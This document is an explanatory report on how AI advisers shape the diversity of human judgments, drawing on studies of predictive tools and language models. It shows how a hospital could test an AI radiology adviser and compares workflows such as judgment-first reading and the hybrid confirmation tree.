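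### Choices that agents make for people

An AI system can also act for a person instead of advising her. In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals used Facebook data from 1,000 Americans, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each person, they arranged 100 pages that the person followed, such as those of musicians or newspapers, in 50 pairs. GPT-4o then chose one page from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the person, while a personalised one was given her age and gender, ten other pages she followed, and a summary of her posts.

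The study's headline figure of 110,000 choices counts the pages people had followed, 110 per person. The researchers analyzed 42,003 pairs after removing those for which an agent gave no usable answer.

| Compared with a random pick from each pair | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (preference for less popular pages) | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Variety of topics within one person's choices | −0.21 | −0.31 |
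| Variety in the personalities of the pages' followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |

(Figures are in standard deviations.)

Both agents favoured popular pages. The personalised agent did so less, but it did more to narrow the range of topics in each person's choices. An adviser tailored to its user could therefore keep people different from one another while making each person more predictable. These choices had no right answers, so they can't show whether personalised advice can protect the variety of a group's errors.

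Nobody in the study relied on an AI agent or received advice, although Columbia Business School, where Matz works, describes the result as showing that people who rely on AI agents make more similar decisions. The "human" choices were random picks between two pages that the person had followed, so they had no tendency to favour the more popular page. If asked to choose, these people might have preferred the more popular page too. The study therefore shows how the agents' choices differ from random picks, and the effect on people who can reject a recommendation could be smaller or absent.

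### What the evidence covers

The results conflict partly because the lung-cancer tool could correct false alarms that many students shared. Stories contain no such mistakes, so ideas from a single source mostly make them more alike. The results also depend on how much people defer to the advice. Spiro found no clear shift towards the language models among Metaculus forecasters, who had little reason to follow them.

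None of these studies shows whether professionals who consult the same chat assistant start to make the same mistakes, which is an important gap for someone approving one. Apart from Spiro's inconclusive test, the evidence on shared errors comes from predictive tools, while the evidence on language models concerns wording, ideas and preferences.

The sizes in the table use different scales, so they can't be ranked against one another.

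| Study and task | Adviser | Comparison | Effect on variety | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues: judgments | Predictive tool | People without advice | Less | Simulated groups did far worse |
| He and colleagues: lung scans, advice while diagnosing | Predictive tool | Students without advice | More varied errors | Error correlation from about 0.36 to 0.08 |
| He and colleagues: lung scans, AI in the workshop only | Predictive tool | Students trained without AI | Little clear change | Dependence penalty from 6 to 7 points |
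| Riedl and Bogert: chess openings | Chess engine, after games | Days before an update | Less | 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations |
| Doshi and Hauser: short stories | Language model | Writers without AI | Less | Similarity up 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 100 |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer: creative tasks | Mostly language models | People without AI | Less | 0.33 standard deviations |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues: uses for objects | Language model, ideas shown unasked | People shown other people's ideas | More | Only with many AI examples |
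| Burtch: contest code | Coding assistants | Contests before ChatGPT | Less in text, no clear change in approach | Distance between texts down about 9% |
| Matz and colleagues: Facebook pages | Language model choosing for people | Random picks | Less distinctive | 0.21 standard deviations (generic), 0.08 (personalised) |

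## Designing a test of an AI adviser

No published study settles whether a particular hospital's radiologists would start to make the same mistakes as a particular AI adviser, so the hospital has to run its own test. Whether the test can detect harm depends mostly on decisions the tester makes before anyone reads a scan.

### Criterion and arms

The tester chooses the criterion first, because it determines what she has to record. To find out whether radiologists reject wrong advice, she needs scans on which the advice is wrong. Testing whether they can still manage alone requires a period without advice, and testing whether they make mistakes on the same scans more often requires several radiologists to read the same set.

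She then chooses which ways of working to compare:

| Arm | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The radiologist never sees advice | Baseline for accuracy and for shared errors |
| Advice first | She sees the advice along with the scan | Effect of the adviser as many products present it |
| Judgment-first | She records a judgment, sees the advice and may revise | Shows which decisions the advice changed |
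| AI alone | The adviser's output counts as the decision | Shows whether the radiologist adds anything |
| Separate judgments, combined afterwards | A fixed rule combines unaided judgments with the adviser's output | Shows whether radiologists need to see the advice at all |

Only the first three arms need participants. The tester can calculate the other two from the unaided readings, as long as she records the tool's output for every scan, including those where nobody sees it.

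Researchers can easily leave out the AI-alone arm and then credit the human–AI team with accuracy that came from the AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI did not do better than the AI alone in any of them.

The judgment-first arm gives more detailed data, but it can't replace the advice-first arm, because people may defend a judgment once they have recorded it.

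### Cases and wrong advice

If each scan has only one reader, the tester can measure average accuracy but can't tell whether radiologists err on the same scans. Testing a committee of three requires at least three readers per scan in each arm, and more readers make the estimate more precise. In ordinary work only one or two radiologists read a scan, so the test normally needs archived scans.

The tester must also know the right answers. He and colleagues counted a growth as cancer if pathologists had confirmed it after surgery, and as benign if it had not changed significantly in three years. A panel of doctors chose ten easy, ten medium and ten hard cases. Using the panel's opinions as the right answers would have been quicker, but a student who avoided a mistake the experts shared would have been marked wrong.

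Some of the advice has to be wrong, so that the tester can tell whether people check it or copy it. It is best to use the tool's real errors, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The tester will usually want more errors than the tool produces in normal use, since a tool that errs on 10% of scans would give her only 12 errors in 120. She should set the proportion of wrong advice before the test and publish it with the results. She will later have to adjust the results for that proportion.

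The person running the test should not show deliberately wrong advice to anyone who is deciding about a living patient. She should tell participants before they agree to take part that some of the advice will be wrong, and tell them afterwards which advice was wrong and what the right answers were. Without that explanation afterwards, they might return to work with a false belief, or distrust a tool that is better than the test made it look.

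If the adviser is a chat assistant, the tester should also keep the same version of the model throughout, save every conversation, and have someone who hasn't seen the radiologists' decisions classify each reply as right, wrong or noncommittal. She should ask participants whether they consulted any other assistant, because radiologists in the unaided group who used a chatbot on their phones could shrink the measured difference between the groups.

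### Pay and pass mark

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that testers can judge a participant's decisions against an ideal only if the participant had enough information to work out, at least in principle, what the ideal decision was. Suppose half the scans in a test show cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. A radiologist who assumes the usual rate will call back too few patients. The tester might conclude that she ignores the tool's warnings, when she was responding sensibly to what she knew. So participants need to know roughly how common cancer is in the test, how often the tool is right, and how serious each kind of mistake is. They can learn some of this from practice cases with feedback.

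The same paper recommends using one scoring rule both to pay people and to evaluate them. The rule should be proper, meaning that people do best by reporting what they believe. One proper rule subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome from a person's pay. A study by He and colleagues used a measure that is not proper, which added a person's confidence, from 1 to 10, for each right answer and subtracted it for each wrong one. Someone who is 60% sure can expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times her stated confidence, so she does best by claiming 10. The measure does no harm as a description of the results, but it would be a bad basis for pay.

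He et al. rewarded only the top performers, ten of them in the first experiment, with about $28 each on average. Rewarding only the best gives participants a reason to take risks and to answer differently from their rivals, which could inflate the variety the test is meant to measure. Paying each participant according to their own score avoids this. However they are paid, participants should be able to decline to judge a scan, as they can at work.

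Before collecting data, the tester writes down the pass mark and registers it publicly, as He and colleagues did with their hypotheses. The mark must account for uncertainty, for example by requiring the entire 95% confidence interval for the change in committee accuracy to lie above −2 points. "Committees must not get worse" is too vague, because a small trial might show no change and still be compatible with a large loss.

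### Why not give advice on every other scan?

The simplest way to randomise is by case, so that each radiologist sees advice on some scans and not on others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release people after arrest on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A predictive tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scored each person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. Among 1,891 first arrests, the advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

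The printout had some influence that this average doesn't show. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). Yet the share of people who had to post cash bail was almost the same (25.2% and 25.6%), because changes towards and away from cash bail nearly cancelled out. Similarly, a tester who looked only at the number of women whom radiologists call back could miss an adviser's influence.

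Randomising by case assumes that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on others. Imai and colleagues tested this assumption and found no evidence against it, though they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak. The assumption is doubtful for an adviser that people use every day. If a radiologist learns from the tool or stops searching carefully because of it, her readings without advice are no longer a fair baseline. Her readings with advice are also unrepresentative, because she has had only half the exposure she would have if the hospital bought the tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that the assumption fails under several plausible models of how people respond to predictions.

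Wang and Baiocchi (2026) calculate the resulting error in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. In one of their models, people agree with a tool more the longer they use it, whether or not it is right. Suppose radiologists reach the same conclusion as the tool on 70% of scans without advice, 80% when they first get advice, and 90% after long use on every scan. If they get advice on a random half of scans, their agreement on those scans settles at 85% instead of 90%.

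If the tool is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, each extra point of agreement with it raises accuracy by 0.8 points, because it adds 0.9 points where the tool is right and removes 0.1 where it is wrong. Full use would raise agreement by 20 points and accuracy by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, but in the trial agreement rises by only 15 points and accuracy by 0.8 × 15 = 12. The trial also understates how often radiologists would share the tool's errors. If two radiologists each follow the tool 85% of the time when it is wrong, independently of each other, both give its wrong answer on 72% of those scans. If they each follow it 90% of the time, both do so on 81%.

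In a second model, the trial instead makes the tool look too good. People tire of the tool's mistakes and start to ignore it, but they tire less when they see advice on only half the scans. In a third, people gradually learn when to trust the tool, and the trial makes it look worse than it would be. These models are deliberately simple, but a tester rarely knows beforehand which is closest to the truth.

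### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose four effects to measure. Write Y for average accuracy at a given point in the trial. The first subscript is 1 if people had advice on all their earlier cases and 0 if they had none, and the second is 1 if they have advice now:

- Global effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₀
- Immediate effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀
- Habituation effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁
- Skilling effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

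The global effect compares always having the adviser with never having it. The immediate effect is what advice does the first time someone gets it, and habituation is what earlier exposure adds to or takes away from that. Adding these two cancels Y₀₁, so:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The skilling effect compares how well people judge after the advice is removed with how well similar people judge who never had it. A negative value means that the people who had the advice now judge worse. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked this kind of comparison with similar doctors who had never used the tool.

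Suppose radiologists have these accuracies six months into a trial:

| | No advice now | Advice now |
|---|---|---|
| No advice before | 70% | 80% |
| Advice on every earlier scan | 67% | 76% |

The global effect is +6 points, the sum of an immediate effect of +10 and a habituation effect of −4. The skilling effect is −3. A tester who measured only the global effect would conclude that the tool is useful, but would miss that its benefit is shrinking and that radiologists have become worse without it. The benefit may be shrinking because they now accept too much incorrect advice or because they ignore too much correct advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The tester can also compare how often new and experienced users follow correct and incorrect advice.

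To estimate all four effects over time, they propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Chance assigns each person to one of these schedules:

1. advice throughout;
2. no advice at all;
3. no advice at first, then advice from a set date until the end;
4. advice at first, then none from a set date until the end.

People on the last two schedules switch on different dates. With five periods, each of these schedules has four possible switch dates, which makes ten groups in all, counting the two that never switch. In the fourth period, for example, the tester compares people getting advice for the first time with people who have always had it and people who have never had it. A tester who wants to measure the effects only at the end needs just four groups, one for each cell of the table above.

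The design needs many participants because each comparison uses only some of them. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, it needed more than about 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when long exposure raised agreement by 20 points, and more than about 3,700 when long exposure raised it by 5. A tester who has few radiologists and wants only the global effect should assign each of them to have advice always or never. This avoids the bias but can't measure the other three effects. If radiologists in different arms share an office and talk about the tool, the tester may have to randomise whole hospitals instead.

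Few trials have examined whether an algorithm's effect changes with exposure or lasts after people lose access. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 in which some people used an algorithm more than once, and only 51 (18.6%) examined either question. They used an AI tool to search for the trials and extract data, and one of the two researchers then checked the data. Of the 274 trials, 52 randomised case by case. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made a median of 28 decisions each.

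Shorter experiments can isolate part of the effect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), one group got advice on each of six tasks, while the other group sometimes got none because the AI declined to give it. Both groups then got identical advice on two more tasks, so any difference in how they treated it must come from their earlier experience. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave half of 199 people advice from a biased AI and then took it away to test whether its influence persisted. Wang and Baiocchi's formulas assume an algorithm that gives one recommendation and doesn't change. A chat assistant that adapts to its user breaks that assumption, so the habituation effect would mix changes in the person with changes in the advice.

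All four effects are averages over people, so they don't show whether people err on the same cases. Habituation could be zero because radiologists are right as often as before, even though they now make their mistakes on the same scans. Repeating the four subtractions with committee accuracy instead of individual accuracy addresses this, but it requires people within each group to read the same scans in the same period.

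### When nobody knows the right answer

A trial in live practice can show how radiologists behave when real patients depend on them, which a test on archived scans with known answers can't. But a live trial has what statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data come from the decisions that the new system is meant to improve. If the judge in Wisconsin required cash bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done after release on a promise. In mammography, women who are called back get further tests, but a cancer in a woman who isn't called back may stay hidden for years.

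Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation solves part of the problem, because it lets a tester compare how many cancers two groups of radiologists missed without knowing either number. Suppose 20,000 women are randomly split into two equal groups, and only one group's radiologists have an AI adviser. The two groups should contain about the same number of cancers, even though nobody knows that number. If the radiologists with advice find 60 cancers and those without find 52, the radiologists with advice must have missed about 8 fewer.

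She can count false alarms directly. Suppose there were 350 with advice and 300 without. With 50 more false alarms and 8 fewer missed cancers, the adviser is better if a missed cancer is more than 50 / 8 = 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend testing a range of such weights and reporting the weights for which each option is clearly better.

The AI-alone arm is harder to evaluate in live practice because nobody knows whether the tool was right when it would have called a woman back and the radiologist didn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results compatible with the data. The range between them is narrow when people and the tool mostly agree.

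In the Wisconsin trial, the range was narrow enough to be useful. Following the tool automatically would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would have behaved well without it. Giving the judge the tool's recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues call these results an illustration because the data were interim. The trial also can't show whether the tool made judges' decisions more alike, because no case went to more than one judge. A hospital therefore needs both a live trial to measure real consequences and a shared set of archived scans to check whether clinicians make the same errors.

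### A worked trial

Suppose a hospital network recruits 40 clinicians and randomly assigns 20 to read scans unaided and 20 to see a tool's advice first. The test uses 120 archived scans, and the tool is wrong on 30 of them. Each clinician reads 60 scans, so each scan gets ten readings in each arm, for a total of 1,200 readings per arm.

The tool must meet two criteria set before the trial. First, at its usual error rate of 10%, the 95% interval for the change in the accuracy of three-person committees must lie entirely above −2 points. Second, on scans where the advice is wrong, clinicians who receive it may be at most 5 points less accurate than unaided clinicians.

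The tester forms committees by a rule that matches how the hospital works. Interviews with 36 physicians showed that doctors often ask for a second opinion and, if the first two disagree, a third. The simulated committees followed that rule, which gives the same decision as a majority vote. They needed a third member on 29% of scans when the students had no advice and 34% when they had advice while diagnosing, so the advice did not suppress disagreement.

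With ten readers per scan there are 120 possible committees of three, few enough to count them all. If seven of the ten readers are right, 98 of the 120 committees have a correct majority, or 82%. If only two are right, 8 committees do, or 7%. Averaging these shares over all the scans gives the committee accuracy for each arm. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Unaided | With advice | Change (95% interval) |
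|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 70% | 78% | +8 points (3 to 13) |
| Accuracy of three-person committees | 76% | 78% | +2 points (−3 to 7) |
| Committee accuracy if errors were independent | 78.4% | 87.6% | |
| Dependence penalty | 2.4 points | 9.6 points | +7.2 points (3 to 11) |
| Accuracy on the 90 scans with right advice | 80% | 96% | +16 points |
| Accuracy on the 30 scans with wrong advice | 40% | 23% | −17 points (−26 to −8) |
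| Scans that most of the ten readers got wrong | 20 | 28 | +8 |

Advice improved individual clinicians' accuracy by 8 points on average, but committees' accuracy by only 2. With advice, a committee is no more accurate than one of its members. This is because clinicians with advice are nearly always right when the advice is right and usually wrong when it is wrong (see the two rows on right and wrong advice), so they can seldom outvote a colleague's mistake.

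The intervals are wide because the 1,200 readings carry much less information than 1,200 independent ones would. In the arm with advice, two clinicians' errors have a correlation of about 0.6. The formula for the effective number of judges gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), so ten readings of one scan are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and all 1,200 are worth about 190. Clinicians also differ in skill, so one person's 60 readings tend to be good or bad together.

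To allow for both, the tester randomly draws 20 clinicians from each arm, 90 scans with right advice and 30 with wrong advice, allowing repeats, and recalculates every figure. She doesn't put two copies of the same clinician on one committee. She repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing more committees from the original clinicians and scans, as He and colleagues did, does not replace this resampling.

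The figures still describe a tool that is wrong on 25% of scans. For real use, the tester has to give less weight to the scans with wrong advice:

| | Tool wrong on 25% of scans, as in the test | Tool wrong on 10%, as in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy, unaided and with advice | 70% and 78% | 76% and 89% |
| Committee accuracy, unaided and with advice | 76% and 78% | 84% and 91% |
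| Dependence penalty, unaided and with advice | 2.4 and 9.6 points | 1.3 and 5.7 points |
| AI alone | 75% | 90% |

For example, the 89% is 0.9 × 96.4% + 0.1 × 22.7%. At the usual error rate, committees gain 7 points from the advice. If the interval for this gain runs from 4 to 10 points, the adviser passes the first mark. It fails the second because clinicians shown wrong advice are 17 points less accurate than unaided clinicians on the same scans, which exceeds the 5-point tolerance. Individual clinicians with advice do slightly worse than the tool alone, which the unadjusted figures do not show.

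Clinicians might check a tool that is right 90% of the time less carefully than this one, so the loss on wrong advice could be larger in practice. The committees' gain also depends on the tool staying accurate. By these figures, advice helps individuals until the tool is wrong on about 49% of scans, but it harms committees from about 31%. If a new scanner raised the error rate to 40%, a check of individual accuracy would still show a benefit even though the advice was harming committees.

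An honest summary would give both verdicts and the conditions each applies to: "At the tool's usual error rate, advice raised the accuracy of three-person committees from 84% to 91%. When the advice was wrong, it lowered clinicians' accuracy from 40% to 23%, a larger drop than the limit set before the trial. In a test with extra tool errors, 28 of 120 scans were misread by most readers with advice, compared with 20 without it." The summary should also state the size of the trial, the uncertainty intervals, how long clinicians had used the tool, and whether they were novices or experts.

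### Signs of failure

Any of these results counts against the adviser, even if individual accuracy has risen:

- At the adviser's usual error rate, committees are less accurate with advice than without it.
- On scans where the advice is wrong, people with advice do much worse than unaided people.
- More scans mislead most of the readers than before, again at the usual error rate.
- People who lose the adviser do worse than people who never had it.
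- People with advice stop declining cases that they can't judge, and get those cases wrong.

Other signs mean that the test itself has failed and can't clear the adviser:

- Each scan had one reader, so nobody could have seen errors coincide.
- The advice was wrong on so few scans that the interval for those scans includes both no harm and serious harm.
- The same people alternated between having and not having advice, and their unaided accuracy drifted during the trial.
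- Unaided readers were right on nearly every scan, which left no room for advice to help and few errors to compare.
- The tester chose the pass mark, the committee rule or the cases to exclude after seeing the results.

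## Workflows that collect human and AI judgments separately

A hospital whose AI adviser fails its test can still use the AI. It can show the radiologist the advice only after she has judged the scan, or never show it to her and combine the two judgments afterwards. The longer the judgments stay separate, the less the AI can influence her, and the more the outcome depends on how the hospital settles disagreements.

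### Recording a judgment first

In a judgment-first procedure, the radiologist records her own decision before she sees the AI's advice, which should keep her from using its answer as her starting point. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why this could matter. In its model, an algorithm picks a shortlist and a person chooses from it. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, because the person adds mistakes but no information.

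The experimental evidence is less clear. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), 531 people recruited online predicted whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. After 14 practice cases, each person judged 25 offenders with help from a tool that estimated the risk. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw the estimate along with the offender's profile. The rest recorded a prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise their prediction.

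Recording a judgment first made no difference to accuracy, which was 57.6% with it and 57.4% without. There was little room for improvement, since the tool was right on only about 66% of offenders. Surprisingly, people who recorded a judgment first gave final risk estimates closer to the tool's, differing by 13.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.1 points for people who saw its estimate immediately. They also reported revising 59% of their estimates because of the tool, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down an estimate made people more aware of the tool's influence. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who recorded a judgment first did become more accurate.

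Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data and found a benefit that the accuracy figures don't show. They compared participants with an imaginary decision-maker who follows advice equally often, but always on the cases where it helps most. This separates what people lose by following advice too often or too rarely from what they lose by following it on the wrong cases. People who recorded a judgment first lost less from following advice too often or too rarely, but slightly more from following it on the wrong cases. Recording a judgment first may therefore bring people's reliance closer to the right level without helping them tell good advice from bad.

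Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer can also make them stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Keeping an answer one is sure of is often sensible, but the pattern held after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right, so unwarranted confidence probably played a part. The analysis was exploratory and very small.

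Answering twice takes longer. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the whole task took 14.9 minutes instead of 11.4, or about 8 seconds more for each of the 25 offenders. Judging a mammogram twice would add more time than that, but the hospital would get an unaided judgment on every scan, which it could use to check whether its radiologists are losing skill.

### Dividing the cases

A hospital can also have either the radiologist or the AI decide each case alone. The radiologist can decide the scans she is sure about and pass the rest to the AI, or the AI can decide the scans on which its score is clear and pass the rest to her. Nobody reads a scan twice, so this takes less work than the other workflows.

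If the radiologist divides the cases, a simple rule is to keep those she is certain about and delegate the rest. Delegating a case she would get wrong can't make the result worse, but the rule works only if she knows which cases those are. Suppose she is right on 70% of scans, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. If she always knows when she is right, she keeps those 70% and the AI gets 80% of the others right, for a total of 94%. If her certainty is unrelated to her accuracy, she keeps a random 70% of scans, and the total is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 80% = 73%, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI. For the division to beat the AI alone, she has to be right on more than 80% of the scans she keeps.

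Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, ran experiments with 902 people in which either the AI passed images to people or people passed images to the AI. The task was to assign photographs of everyday objects and animals to one of ten categories, and the AI was an old image classifier. The combination beat the AI alone when the AI passed images to people, even if the people were not very good at the task, but not when people passed images to the AI.

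People delegated badly because they misjudged which images they could classify, not because they disliked algorithms. They seemed to appreciate the AI's help, and when the researchers taught them a good rule for delegating, they followed it consistently but improved only slightly. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved people's ability to judge their own skill and experts were sometimes worse at this than novices, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its radiologists would do better.

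Letting the AI divide the cases avoids that problem, but the radiologists then judge independently only on the scans they receive. If the AI confidently clears a scan that shows a tumour, no radiologist sees it, and every hospital that uses the same AI in this way would miss the same tumour.

### Two separate judgments and a tiebreaker

The hybrid confirmation tree gives every case to both a person and an AI. Berger and colleagues describe its steps:

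1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Because at least one person always supports the final answer, the AI can never decide a case alone. To compare the tree with ordinary AI advice, write *p* for the share of cases a person gets right unaided and *a* for the share the AI gets right. If all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

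pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If *H* and *F* are again the shares of right and wrong advice that a person follows when it contradicts her, the accuracy of one person with advice is:

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH

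Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The tree is then right with probability 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. It requires a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happens in 38% of cases. Now suppose people receive the AI's advice instead. When it contradicts their own judgment, they follow it 34% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong, the average rates in Berger and colleagues' data. They are then right with probability 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 75.4%.

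The advice-following rates correspond to a d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) of about 0.43 and a c (the tendency to reject advice) of about 0.63. To match the tree, advised people would have to follow 70% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.05. The tiebreaker reaches these rates without evaluating any advice because it is right 70% of the time.

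### The results in ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting fake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting re-arrest. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided, placed the AI's answer between their two judgments, and worked out which decision the tree would have produced. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

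The tree was more accurate than the advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), though the interval included zero in four of the datasets. In at least three of the ten, the advised people had recorded a judgment before they saw the advice. The tree was still about 5 points more accurate in those three, though one of the intervals included zero. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on comparing it with people who saw the advice before making a judgment.

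A hospital would probably gain less than the pooled figure of 4.45 points, because re-arrest predictions make up more than half of the cases and have one of the largest gains, 5.8 points. The average gain is 2.8 points across the four medical datasets, and the unweighted average of all ten gains is 3.4.

The tree's main weakness is that it performs poorly when the AI is wrong. In those cases, it was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people. The tree was still more accurate than advised people overall, because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the tree beat advised people by 10.4 points in those cases. If the gaps between the tree and advised people stayed the same at other error rates, advised people would be more accurate overall once the AI was right in fewer than about 53% of cases.

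Wrong AI answers can become final decisions because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 53% of the time. The tree therefore protects radiologists' judgments better than it protects the variety of final decisions. In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, a wrong AI answer becomes the final decision 51% of the time with the tree and 44% of the time with advice, while an unaided person errs on 30% of cases. If two hospitals use the same AI, then among the cases it gets wrong, both hospitals reach the wrong decision 26% of the time with the tree, 19% with advice and 9% without AI.

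### How much of the gain comes from the second person?

The tree sometimes uses two people, while the comparison always uses one, so part of its advantage may come from the extra person. Berger and colleagues report that the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases (a supplementary table puts the lowest rate at 20%). One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the advised person a colleague too. Suppose she judges the case, sees the advice and may revise, and if she still disagrees with the AI, a second person who hasn't seen the advice decides. The table applies the same assumptions as before to this and other workflows:

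| Workflow | People per case | Right overall | Right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of three people, no AI | 2.42 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| AI alone | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| One person with advice | 1 | 75.4% | 56% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1.38 | 82.6% | 49% |
| Advice, then a second person if they still disagree | 1.27 | 83.1% | 39% |

(The majority needs a third person only when the first two disagree.)

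On these assumptions, advice with a second person is slightly more accurate than the tree and needs fewer people, but it lets through more of the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the calculation assumes independent errors. The calculation suggests that most of the tree's gain in accuracy may come from the second person rather than from separating the judgments. A hospital that chooses the tree should do so partly to keep radiologists judging unaided.

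Some of the gain also comes from tiebreakers siding with the AI much more often than advised people did. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases. Together with the 53% rate when the AI was wrong, this gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. So tiebreakers were hardly better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Siding with the AI more often helped because it was right in about 62% of disagreements. By these averages, always accepting the AI's answer would have been about as accurate as the tree.

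People can sometimes do better by learning to take more advice, as the fake hotel reviews show. The AI was right on 87% of them, while unaided people did little better than chance. When people saw the AI's answers and were told how accurate it was, they did 6 points better than the tree. But more deference doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. The participants followed the advice slightly too often, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions.

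### When the tiebreaker becomes the weak point

In the tree, an AI's answer is overruled only if two people both contradict it. This improves on the AI alone only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, two who agree are right 84.5% of the time (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)). If the AI is right in 95% of cases, the tree is right in only 88.9%, because tiebreakers wrongly overrule the AI more often than they correct it.

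Real people share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree on six datasets. Only the one on fake videos is also among the ten. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people on all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

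The AI systems in the ten datasets are also old, ranging from a simple statistical model of re-arrest to ChatGPT 3.5, the only chat assistant among them. Where current systems are much more accurate, the tree would gain less from human judgments. A hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy to keep a person responsible for each decision, but it should measure that loss.

Better tiebreakers reduce the problem. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the first reader 70%, a tiebreaker who is right 90% of the time raises the tree's accuracy from 88.9% to 95.3%. In five datasets that allowed this comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and 5.6 points for the strongest. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse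 than advice for all three groups of first readers. A hospital should therefore have trainees read first and its best radiologists settle disagreements.

The hospital can also adjust the threshold at which the AI recommends calling a woman back. At one extreme, the AI recommends calling back everyone, so a woman is called back if either radiologist recommends it. At the other, the AI never recommends a call-back, so both radiologists must recommend one. Settings in between let the hospital trade missed cancers against false alarms, which a majority vote among people doesn't allow.

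### AI as a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening already works much like the hybrid confirmation tree. As *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains, most countries other than the United States have two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration panel decides if they disagree. In some programmes, the second reader can see what the first one decided. Replacing one reader with an AI turns double reading into a hybrid confirmation tree if neither the remaining reader nor the arbitrators see the AI's answer.

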